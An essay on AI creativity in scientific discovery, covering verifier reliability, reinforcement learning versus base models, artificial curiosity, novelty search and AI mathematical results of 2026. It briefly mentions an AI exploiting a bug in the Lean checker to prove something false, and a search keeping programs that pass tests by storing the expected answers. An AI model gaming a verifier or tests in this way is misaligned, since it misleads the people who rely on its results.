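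A good evaluator is not always enough, because in a large enough search space, a generator that knows too little may never produce anything worth keeping. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that outside mathematics and computing, a shortage of good ideas can hold the search back. Its system researches the problem before proposing code, and this improved on evolution alone. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) similarly criticizes AlphaEvolve for having no body of scientific knowledge to draw on and only the prompt to guide it. Both papers call for better-informed variation, which is further evidence against reading "blind" as "random".

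### How reliable the test must be

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 3,000 attempts all fail is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. On average, three will succeed. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model often returns to the same wrong idea, so it needs more attempts to reach the same probability.

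Someone still has to find the three right answers among the 3,000 attempts. A perfect verifier would pass only those three. A verifier that also passes 1% of wrong answers would let through about 30 of the 2,997 wrong ones, so only about one in eleven of the answers that pass would be right. Making more attempts would not improve that ratio, since 30,000 attempts would yield about 30 right answers and 300 wrong ones that pass. A better verifier would improve it. If the verifier passed only one wrong answer in 10,000, an average of 0.3 wrong answers would pass in 3,000 attempts.

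Harder problems need more reliable verifiers. If the chance of success is one in a million, three million attempts will produce three right answers on average. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers would also pass about 30,000 of them, too many for an expert to read.

This is why the method works so well for formal proofs. A proof checker verifies every step, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. It doesn't check whether the theorem is interesting or whether someone translated it correctly into formal language. Software tests are somewhat weaker because they check only particular cases. If a test for a sorting program uses three lists, a program that stores those three lists already sorted will pass without being able to sort. Cumulative selection makes this kind of flaw worse because the search keeps whatever scores well and builds on it.

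In mathematics without formal proofs, developers often check only the final answer, and a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using the hardest problems their models had solved. A model without reinforcement learning had solved 25 of these from a set of school problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. On a harder competition set, this held for five of six problems, excluding a seventh that was ambiguous. So checking only the answer worked fairly well here, though less well on the harder set.

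For many scientific questions, the only quick judge is a person or another model. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), Artiles, Weiss and colleagues trained a judge of research ideas. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks and scored all 3,353,896 combinations of three. One score measured how well the blocks fit together, and another how unlikely existing researchers were to combine them. Using only data from before 2025, they selected less than 1% of the combinations and recovered those in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, the rate was 3.24 times chance, even with extra weight on unlikely ones. A judge like this can help narrow a list, but it performs worst on new combinations, which matter most here, and an idea that gets into a paper may still be wrong.

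### What reinforcement learning adds

FunSearch used a test to select programs without changing the model, whereas reinforcement learning uses the test to train the model itself. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model new abilities or only makes it more likely to do what the base model (the model after pretraining) could already do.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Most of the mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

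The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could.

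Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%, and that training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. Average success on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only A. Silver and colleagues had seen something similar in AlphaGo. The network trained on human games was the weaker player, but the search worked better with its suggestions, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

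Yue and colleagues found that another kind of training, distillation, extended what a model could solve. A small model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. This shows that training can add abilities to a small model, but it doesn't show how the stronger model acquired them.

A weakness of the standard training method is that the model learns only from its own attempts. When Yue and colleagues compared training algorithms, they took eight attempts per problem. If the chance of success is 0.1%, eight attempts include a correct one less than 1% of the time, so the model almost never gets an example to learn from. A curriculum, which orders the training so that the model builds up to harder problems, might raise its chances enough for it to solve some of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize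 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that this kind of reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts in training to 32, the trained model improved slightly at large k but still lost to the base model. They left open whether much larger training runs would change the result, and also suggested letting models interact with an environment over many steps.

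The dispute partly depends on what it means to say that a model "could already" do something. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough attempts, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, so they tested only practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. But improvements at each step multiply over a long solution, so training can put a proof within practical reach even if the base model could already produce every step. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the figure to 90% per step, the model will succeed about 12% of the time.

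Move 37 raises a similar problem. If the network trained on human games had drawn 10,000 moves at random according to its own probabilities, it would have had about a 63% chance of picking move 37 at least once. By a generous enough standard, it could already play the move. The discovery was finding out that the move was good, which the network had no way to do.

The case for generating and testing therefore does not depend on how this dispute turns out. If Yue and colleagues are right, a base model with a good verifier and enough attempts can already find the solutions, and reinforcement learning reduces the number of attempts needed. If they are wrong, training can also expand the range of solutions the model proposes. Either way, the system needs a test, and in AlphaGo, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve the test came from people or from the rules of a game.

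Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks true invention will take more than generating and testing. In his view, a truly creative system would have to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go, not just find a new strategy for playing it. A program can easily check who has won a game of Go, but nobody has yet written one that can tell whether a new game deserves centuries of study.

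## The case that machines lack curiosity

### Good students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, judges AlphaGo much as Hassabis does. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he calls move 37 a straight-A student's answer to a problem defined by the rules of Go, and says a breakthrough on Einstein's level would have been to invent those rules.

At school, Wolf could tell where a professor was heading and guess what an exam would ask. He went on to a doctorate and found he was a mediocre researcher who could invent little beyond minor variations on known theories and struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks people are wrong to picture Newton or Einstein as a scaled-up top student, and that they make the same mistake about AI. Tests such as Humanity's Last Exam consist of very hard questions with settled answers, so a high score shows that a model is a good student.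 Wolf thinks science advances most when somebody asks "What if everyone is wrong about this?" even though the textbooks and experts agree, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the earth goes round the sun.

Wolf thinks developers' aims are part of the cause, because they want helpful assistants and an assistant that keeps challenging its user is not very helpful. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had forecast that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. Fortune (2025) quotes Wolf's complaint that models produce what is most likely, whereas in discovery and art people usually want what is most interesting.

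Einstein and Infeld thought that formulating a problem often matters more than solving it, which "may be merely a matter of mathematical or experimental skill". Franceschelli and Musolesi similarly find that language models tend to produce their most original outputs from original prompts, and that the output is usually bland without a good prompt. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) blame the training, since they consider today's models "largely optimised to predict, not to wonder". They want systems that look for anomalies and contradictions.

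Wolf's examples cover several different abilities. Copernicus doubted what nearly everyone believed. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier saw a new use for something familiar, as Zhuangzi did with the gourd, when they proposed editing genes with CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses. They did not need to think anyone was wrong. Special relativity was an extraordinary answer to a question other physicists were already asking, because the theory of electromagnetism did not fit with Newton's mechanics. Answering a question is not always easier than asking it. Pierre de Fermat wrote his last theorem in the margin of a book, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

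Solving problems would not be enough for AI to prove Wolf wrong. He expected AI to soon write a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians could, and said in advance that he would not count it as the kind of breakthrough he meant. In mathematics, he would be impressed by a connection between unrelated fields that opened up a new area of research.

### Rewarding surprise

Computer scientists have been building versions of curiosity into machines since about 1990. Many did so because a reinforcement learning system improves only when it receives a reward, and some rewards are so rare that a system acting at random will never find one.

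Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave their system an extra reward whenever it failed to predict the result of its own action. The reward was

r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂ − φ‖²,

where φ is a list of numbers describing what the agent sees after acting, φ̂ is its prediction of that list, and η sets the size of the reward. If the prediction is (2, 1) and the outcome is (2, 3), the squared distance between them is 4, and with η = 1 the reward is 2.

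If φ, the description of the scene, contained every pixel, an agent could watch leaves in a breeze forever, since it would never learn to predict where each leaf goes next. The researchers therefore trained a network to identify which action the agent had taken from the scene before and after it. The leaves move whatever the agent does, so including them in φ would not help the network identify the action.

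"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" tests a curious agent in a version of the video game Doom, on a map of nine rooms where the game gave a reward only for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, the curious version found the vest every time, and the same learning algorithm without curiosity never found it. At 350 steps, the curious version succeeded in 66% of runs. At the shorter distance, it still found the vest when random noise replaced 40% of the picture.

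In Super Mario Bros., the researchers switched off all the game's rewards. The agent still got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying early meant seeing the same few scenes again. But it always fell into a pit that took an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump, so it never saw anything on the far side that might have surprised it.

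These systems are small and old by today's standards, but the pit illustrates a general weakness. A reward for surprise can lead an agent beyond what it has already seen, but gives it no information about what lies past a step it never manages to take.

### The noisy screen

Suppose an agent receives a reward equal to its prediction error and can either watch a screen of random noise or explore a maze. It can never predict the noise, so its error there stays at 1.0 however long it watches. In the maze, its error falls from 1.0 on the first visit to 0.6 on the second and 0.3 on the third. Three visits to the screen earn 3.0 and three visits to the maze earn 1.9, so the agent learns to watch the screen.

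Now suppose its reward is learning progress, or how much its error falls from one visit to the next. The agent gets no reward from the screen. It gets 0.4 from the maze on the second visit and 0.3 on the third. Once it knows the maze, its error stops falling and the reward drops to zero, so it has a reason to go somewhere else.

In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber recounts that his 1990 system rewarded error and that he switched to rewarding improvement in 1991. He imagines a world where every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. An agent rewarded for improvement will learn to open the next red box, even though it has never seen what is inside.

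Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines progress in terms of data compression. Let h be everything the agent has observed so far, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits it needs to store h using its current model p of the world. The better the model predicts, the fewer bits it needs. The reward for an update from p_old to p_new is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

If the old model needs 1,000 bits and the new one needs 700, the reward is 300. Both models have to compress the same observations, because otherwise the agent could raise its reward by moving somewhere easier to predict. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery. Newton's law of gravity counts as one because a short formula shortens the description of a vast number of falling apples and orbiting planets. He thinks the same drive explains why people enjoy music and jokes, and why a dark room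 and a noisy screen are equally boring.

Whether something looks like noise depends on the learner. A learner that only counts how often digits follow one another can predict the digits of π no better than by guessing, even though a short program can produce them all. An agent that looks for statistical patterns would give up on π, just as it gives up on the screen. A question that is too hard for the agent now can seem as dull as one with no answer, and many important problems in science have been too hard for everyone for decades. Human researchers sometimes keep going for years without measurable progress, though a reward for progress alone would give them no reason to.

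Measuring progress also takes a lot of computation, since the agent has to retest its models on its whole history. Schmidhuber's practical systems used approximations, and Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible method in 2017, which is partly why they rewarded error and filtered out the leaves. Their filter can also fail. If the agent holds a television's remote control, its actions do affect what appears on the screen, and pressing buttons at random could become rewarding again. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022), a survey of the field, mentions rewarding the variance of prediction errors as another way to handle noisy surroundings. If several models have all learned that the screen shows noise, they will make the same useless guess, so their errors will hardly differ.

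### Novelty without a goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who work on evolutionary algorithms, tried ignoring the goal altogether. Their method, novelty search, keeps an archive of how earlier candidates behaved and favours new candidates that behave differently. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper that builds on the method, gives the formula for a candidate's novelty as

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)],

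where μ₁ to μ_k are the k most similar behaviours in the archive. If a robot finishes its run through a maze at a point 2, 4 and 6 metres from the three nearest earlier finishing points, its novelty is 4 metres.

A search can sometimes reach a goal fastest by ignoring it. If a maze has a dead end that stops just short of the exit, a search that rewards robots for getting close to the exit will fill the dead end with them, because every way out first leads further from the exit. Cziko's cautious doctor is stuck at the low dose in the same way. Novelty search stops rewarding the dead end once a few robots have finished there, so it moves on. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search solved such a maze in far fewer attempts than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. On a harder maze, the search that rewarded closeness almost always failed.

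Novelty search works in a maze because there are a limited number of places to finish. Research ideas can differ from one another in endless ways, most of them pointless. Someone also has to decide how to measure the difference between two results. In a maze, it is the distance in metres, but there is no agreed measure of how far one theory in biology is from another.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, combine novelty with learning. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. The output is novel if there is always something harder to predict further on, so that for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ with

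E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if seeing more of the earlier items always helps, so that

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A screen of noise fails because the observer soon learns that it is noise, and after that everything on it is equally hard to predict. A screen that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails for the opposite reason, since the observer can't use the earlier channels to predict the next one.

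Whether a system passes depends on the observer. A mouse can't predict a series of new aircraft designs, but it can't learn from them either. A student of aerospace engineering can learn from them and still be surprised, while an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them. AlphaGo passed with human players as the observers, because they improved by studying its play and later versions still beat them with unexpected moves. Strictly, no system can pass forever in a game with finitely many positions, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, passed for about a month before its new abilities began to level off.

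Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models fail the test because a model trained on a fixed body of text learns a fixed distribution, and an observer who had learned the same distribution would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. No human reader has learned that distribution, though, so people might keep finding the output new for a very long time. Hughes and colleagues also granted that a model could escape the argument if its input kept changing while it worked and something outside it checked the results. Many of today's agents work in roughly that way.

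### Training language models to propose research

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) tried to train two small open language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to come up with better research ideas. They borrow the biologists' term "night science" for the loose, intuitive part of research that comes before careful testing. They trained the models on the titles of 4,414 US National Science Foundation grants and tested them on 491 others. Given only a title, the model had to write a research proposal.

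The model could take up to five actions. It could search the literature, simulate a debate with experts, write a draft, or stop. In an action called "spark", it reversed an assumption and reframed the problem, which is close to Wolf's question about whether everyone is wrong. It also chose how adventurous to be. For example, a cautious search used the proposal's own terms, while an adventurous one looked in distant fields. The reward was the average of an AI judge's scores for distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance.

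The researchers compared the models' proposals with those that had won the grants. The winning proposals are not public, so GPT-5.1 reconstructed them from abstracts, project reports and later papers, which gave the reconstructions the benefit of hindsight. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reconstructions from 2.5% to 56.3% on originality and from 0.5% to 29.9% on predicted citations. The larger model reached 68.7% on originality and 33.2% on predicted citations. The models' proposals also became more varied in the kind of research they described.

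Randomness could not explain the gains. The researchers trained another version that could adjust only its temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and it scored 19.8% on originality and 11.5% on citations. This is further evidence against Sutton's claim that whatever is new in a model's output comes from chance. Adding a second reward for the individual steps raised originality to 61.6% but lowered the citation result to 26.2%. For a grant about online video lectures, this version proposed lectures with deliberate mistakes for students to find. This is a more interesting idea than GPT-4.1's suggestion of a lecture chatbot, though the proposal also contained figures that nobody could verify.

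AI judges supplied both the reward and the main results, so some of the improvement may come from learning what such judges score highly. Two people who rated a sample agreed with the judges about three-quarters of the time. Even after training, the models lost about two-thirds of the comparisons on predicted citations. Every task also began with the title of a grant, so the models learned to find new questions within a subject that someone had already decided was worth studying.

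They also rewarded distance from earlier papers, which resembles novelty search more than learning progress. AutoDiscovery, a system that Kargupta and colleagues cite, comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea. It searches for scientific findings using Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes a system's beliefs. If a system gives a hypothesis a 50% chance before an experiment and 90% afterwards, the surprise is 0.53 bits. If the estimate stays at 50%, the surprise is zero. Pure noise doesn't change the system's beliefs, so it earns no reward.

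### Twenty questions about future papers

Wolf suggested testing models on a recent discovery that they could not know about, to see whether they would start to ask the right questions. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) uses a similar test. A model has to work out the main idea of a paper it has not seen by asking multiple-choice questions. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a second model that knows the idea then picks one. An answer with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so a hint the model expected counts for little and one that surprises it counts for a lot.

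In Wen and colleagues' example, the hidden idea is ResNet, an influential neural network design. The model's first question is about the field. It gives the answer, computer vision, a probability of 0.30, so that answer counts as 1.74 bits of hints. Two more answers bring the total to 7.38 bits, and the model then has the idea. The researchers prove that a model that needs K bits of hints has at least a 2^−K chance of producing the idea without hints, which is about 1 in 170 for 7.38 bits.

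One study used 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. The best single model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits of information to reach a paper's idea, about as much as twenty choices among eleven equally likely options. A combination of three models needed 55.8 bits. At 69.9 bits, the theorem guarantees only about one chance in 10²¹ of reaching the idea unaided.

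That number is a lower limit, so the real chance may be much higher. Even a human expert would be very unlikely to think of the particular idea that another group was about to publish, because a field has a great many good ideas still to be found. Wen and colleagues say that a model can have good ideas without being able to reach a chosen target in few bits. The method is more useful for comparing models. GLM 5.3, an open model, needed 102.4 bits, and a comparison with its predecessor suggested that further training after pretraining can substantially reduce the number of bits needed.

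The test covers only part of what Wolf asked for. Most good deep-learning papers are not revolutionary, and the model starts from a fixed list of existing topics. Its questions also have the advantage that someone already knows the answers, while a researcher with a new question has no one to ask whether it is the right one.

### Whether a reward is all that curiosity needs to be

A defender of artificial curiosity can say that these systems lack only better engineering. On Schmidhuber's theory, a baby dropping a spoon and a physicist designing an experiment are both looking for patterns that they can learn but have not yet learned. A machine rewarded for finding such patterns would then be curious in the only sense that matters for discovery. Its designers chose that reward, but evolution gave people their curiosity, and nobody thinks less of human curiosity for that. The machine may feel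 nothing, which matters to someone who judges creativity by the maker, but the quality of a question does not depend on whether anyone enjoyed asking it.

I find this convincing about the feeling, but less convincing about which questions to ask. Suppose an agent spends a year at a railway station learning the timetable. The timetable is new to the agent and learnable, and knowing it makes the year's observations much easier to compress, so the reward is large. But the agent has learned almost nothing useful anywhere else. Schmidhuber can reply that learning about gravity would bring more reward in the long run because gravity applies to so much more, but that depends on the agent leaving the station. Hughes and colleagues worry about a similar outcome, in which an open-ended system working on mathematics ends up pursuing obscure theorems.

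People waste curiosity too, on crosswords and gossip. In science, other people help correct this by ignoring most results and following up a few. Hughes and colleagues suggest that language models could do the same for machines, since they have absorbed a sense of what people find interesting. That would probably keep an agent away from the timetable. But a model trained on existing text will tend to reflect existing tastes, and according to Wolf, the most important questions are those that go against them.

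Learning progress also requires a system that can learn. If the parameters of an agent's model are fixed, the agent can show progress only in its notes or in how it answers after reading them. It can register that an experiment changed its estimate, as in AutoDiscovery, but it loses that progress when it loses the notes. It could be curious during one project and have to start again with the next.

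### Whether people can supply the questions

The other reply is that machines do lack curiosity, but that this doesn't matter much because scientists already have far more questions than they have time to answer. If machines answered even a modest share of them, innovation could speed up a great deal, even if people thought of every question. People have already used FunSearch in this way.

This is a good answer to the claim that machines without curiosity cannot contribute to discovery. Wolf's claim was narrower. He thought that a small number of breakthroughs account for most of a century's progress, and that they start with questions nobody has listed. If he is right, people will still have to do the most important part after machines have answered the listed questions, and progress will depend on how fast people can do it.

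The division of labour is also hard to maintain in practice, because many questions arise only during the work. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 experiments overnight and a scientist has time to read about ten of them in the morning. If the agent picks the ten that best answer the original question, the scientist may never see the result that should have changed the question.

In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that mould had killed the bacteria around it in one of his dishes. He was not looking for an antibiotic, and nobody could have given him the question beforehand. An agent rewarded for prediction error might well have flagged the same dish, because the result was unexpected. But it would also have flagged cracked and mislabelled dishes, and the agent or a person would still have had to recognise that the mould was the anomaly worth another experiment.

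## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

Mathematics avoids most of the difficulty that Fleming's dish presents. A solution to a problem that has been famous for decades would clearly matter, and a proof checker can verify whether it is correct. If AI can produce work that is both new and good, this should be easiest to see in mathematics.

### From Erdős to Riemann

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of short, hard questions. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to them as AI's greatest mathematical successes so far. The first answers had to be checked for novelty, because a problem listed as open may already have been solved in a forgotten paper. In January, Tony Feng and colleagues reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that they had run Google's Gemini on 700 Erdős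 conjectures listed as open in a database. They settled 13, of which five had solutions that seemed to be new and eight had solutions already in the literature. They thought these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data and nobody notices.

The next result concerns a well-known problem, so obscurity can't explain it. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. Some longer distances occur more often. Each point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1 gives about 8n pairs. With larger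 grids and better-chosen distances, Erdős made the count grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0 the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved the problem. The conjecture is false, so for some fixed ε there are arrangements of n points, with n arbitrarily large, that exceed n^(1+ε). Mathematicians had regarded the problem as one of the central questions of discrete geometry.

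On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimate the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. But the model made no progress on about ten problems for each one where it did, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result was nearer $1,000 to $11,000.

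Sources differ on how many of these proofs a computer has checked. Leech and colleagues say that 42% have a complete certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The Xena Project, which promotes this kind of mathematics, says that about 45% of the papers came with checkable code. The lower figure is safer because it counts only complete certificates. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. On November 20, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed.

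In the same month OpenAI published a faster way of multiplying large matrices, and on November 24 it added a proof that no method can be fundamentally faster. Andreas Maier explained the result that month. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations, and mathematicians had wanted to know the smallest possible ω since Strassen's work in 1969. The schoolbook method gives 3, applying Strassen's trick repeatedly gives 2.81, and the 48 multiplications that AlphaEvolve found would give about 2.79. Other methods had brought ω down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the smallest value to be 2. OpenAI's method and proof together put it at exactly 9/4, or 2.25. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means a billion operations instead of the schoolbook method's trillion.

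The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes below x differs from a simple prediction by at most roughly √x. One of OpenAI's October papers had proved a limit of roughly x^(7/8), the first result of its kind. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the October bound allows an error of about 10²¹ in the prediction, while the hypothesis allows only about 10¹².

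On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis and of a more general version, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled, that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker also accepted them. Five days later, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers. Using several checkers matters because Aaronson had warned that a motivated AI could exploit a bug in Lean to prove something false, and six programs are unlikely to share a bug.

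The other proof of the Riemann Hypothesis released on the day of Alpöge's announcement shows the value of such checking. Ravi Vakil released it as a draft in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Its author, Alessandro Masullo, had worked without AI, and another mathematician had been examining his argument for months. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that the draft was 940 pages long and that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

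### What Alpöge supplied and what Claude supplied

Most of the October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settles a simpler counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats (the zero 2 of (x − 2)² counts twice). If each solution counts as a zero ten times, there are at most ten solutions.

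Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had combined two ideas that avoided this problem in a simplified setting, and he worked out which real setting resembled it. Claude then got much further than he had. It suggested replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, a standard construction, with each link replacing one repetition. For a sum of length X, it proposed a chain of √X links. Alpöge thinks this suggestion will astonish other mathematicians.

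Alpöge admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people, if any, know all of that well, so part of Claude's advantage was probably its breadth of knowledge. Much of the proof therefore looks like combinational creativity on a very large scale, as one would expect from pretraining. But nobody can yet say how much of it is combination, because nobody has understood the whole argument.

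### An old trick in two new places

Reacting to the October release, the mathematician Roman Sauer says that mathematicians tend to apply the same few tricks again and again. His own is to replace a manifold with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how moving systems behave on average.

A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, such as the surface of a doughnut. If a thread winds around the doughnut at a suitable angle, it never returns to its starting point. Infinitely many such threads, side by side, cover the whole surface. Mathematicians call each thread a leaf and can learn about the surface by averaging over the leaves. Sauer's substitute for a manifold also consists of leaves, but they only have to fit together well enough for averages to make sense.

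Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun about a large-scale version of curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he found the trick and these papers in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which in his view "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative".

This is combinational creativity in Boden's sense. The trick and the two problems already existed, and the new part was seeing that the trick could help solve them. The source's author recognised it within a day, which also answers Sutton's complaint that the internet is too big to search for the nearest source. The source contained an important ingredient of the solutions but not the solutions themselves, and Sauer, who knew the trick better than anyone, was stunned to see where it led. Someone could still call this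 rearranging what people had already made, but by Sauer's account a good deal of human mathematics is also rearrangement.

The October bound on the primes also shows that how important a theorem is and how original its proof is are separate questions. The 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues call the result's significance unprecedented, but they also report one assessment of its originality as "nothing much". A list of famous problems that AI has solved therefore doesn't settle how creative the solutions were.

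### A code that nobody recognised

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked since about 2009 towards proving Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, using arithmetic on a clock with p hours. If some choice of the variables satisfies every equation, it is easy to find. Each guess for x₁ determines x₂ and every other variable connected to it, so there are only p guesses to try. But if even 1% of the equations are wrong, a single wrong equation can give incorrect values for every variable worked out from it.

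The conjecture is that, when p is large enough, finding a choice of the variables that satisfies even 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even if some choice satisfies 99% of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It would imply that, for many practical problems, such as dividing a network in two so as to cut as many links as possible, no fast method can get closer to the best answer than existing ones do, unless every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also easy to solve.

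Attempts to prove the conjecture rely on codes, which are ways to write a message with so much redundancy that a checker can catch errors by reading a few entries. The Hadamard code adds up every possible selection of the message's bits and records whether each total is odd or even. Two bits a and b become the four entries 0, a, b and a + b, and ten bits become 1,024 entries. The Long Code records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message, so ten bits need 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, a number with 309 digits.

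A noise test checks whether two entries with slightly different labels agree. It suits unique games, where each equation also compares just two values, but it works poorly for the Hadamard code, where an entry's label lists which bits of the message to add up. Suppose each item in the label has a 1% chance of changing. If the message contains a single 1, the two entries disagree 1% of the time. If it contains a hundred 1s, they disagree about 43% of the time, so even a correct codeword often fails the test.

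OpenAI's model proved the conjecture with a code that has neither of the old structures. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the messages that Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, sent him on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and described it as recursive and alien. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed another AI model to collect claims scattered through it.

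Three weeks later she had studied the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others. In a lecture abstract that appears in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the new code "Hadamard with a noise test". It sounded less alien by then, because she could describe it in terms of two things her field had known for decades. But it was more than a combination of the two, because specialists already had both and had not managed to make them work together. That took a code built on a tree, an idea nobody had. The model therefore had to make a new tool, rather than find a new use for an existing one as in Sauer's case.

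I would call the code exploratory creativity, though it may be more than that. The model answered Khot's question as he had posed it, and the code fits into a familiar kind of argument, so the rules of the field did not change. But the code made something possible that was not possible with the codes people had thought of using. Whether that counts as transformation depends on how deep the change is. One sign of depth would be other mathematicians using the code to settle other questions. Moshkovitz already finds a few ingredients of the proof interesting in their own right, including a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one. She also suspects that a more natural code might do the same job, which would make this one look more like a lucky find.

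The code is good evidence against the claim that a model's output is either copied or random. A Lean certificate shows that the argument works, and someone who had spent about 17 years on the problem did not recognise the argument's main idea. Sutton could make an exception for this model, as he does for Claude Code, because a model working on proofs also has a clear way to judge its attempts.

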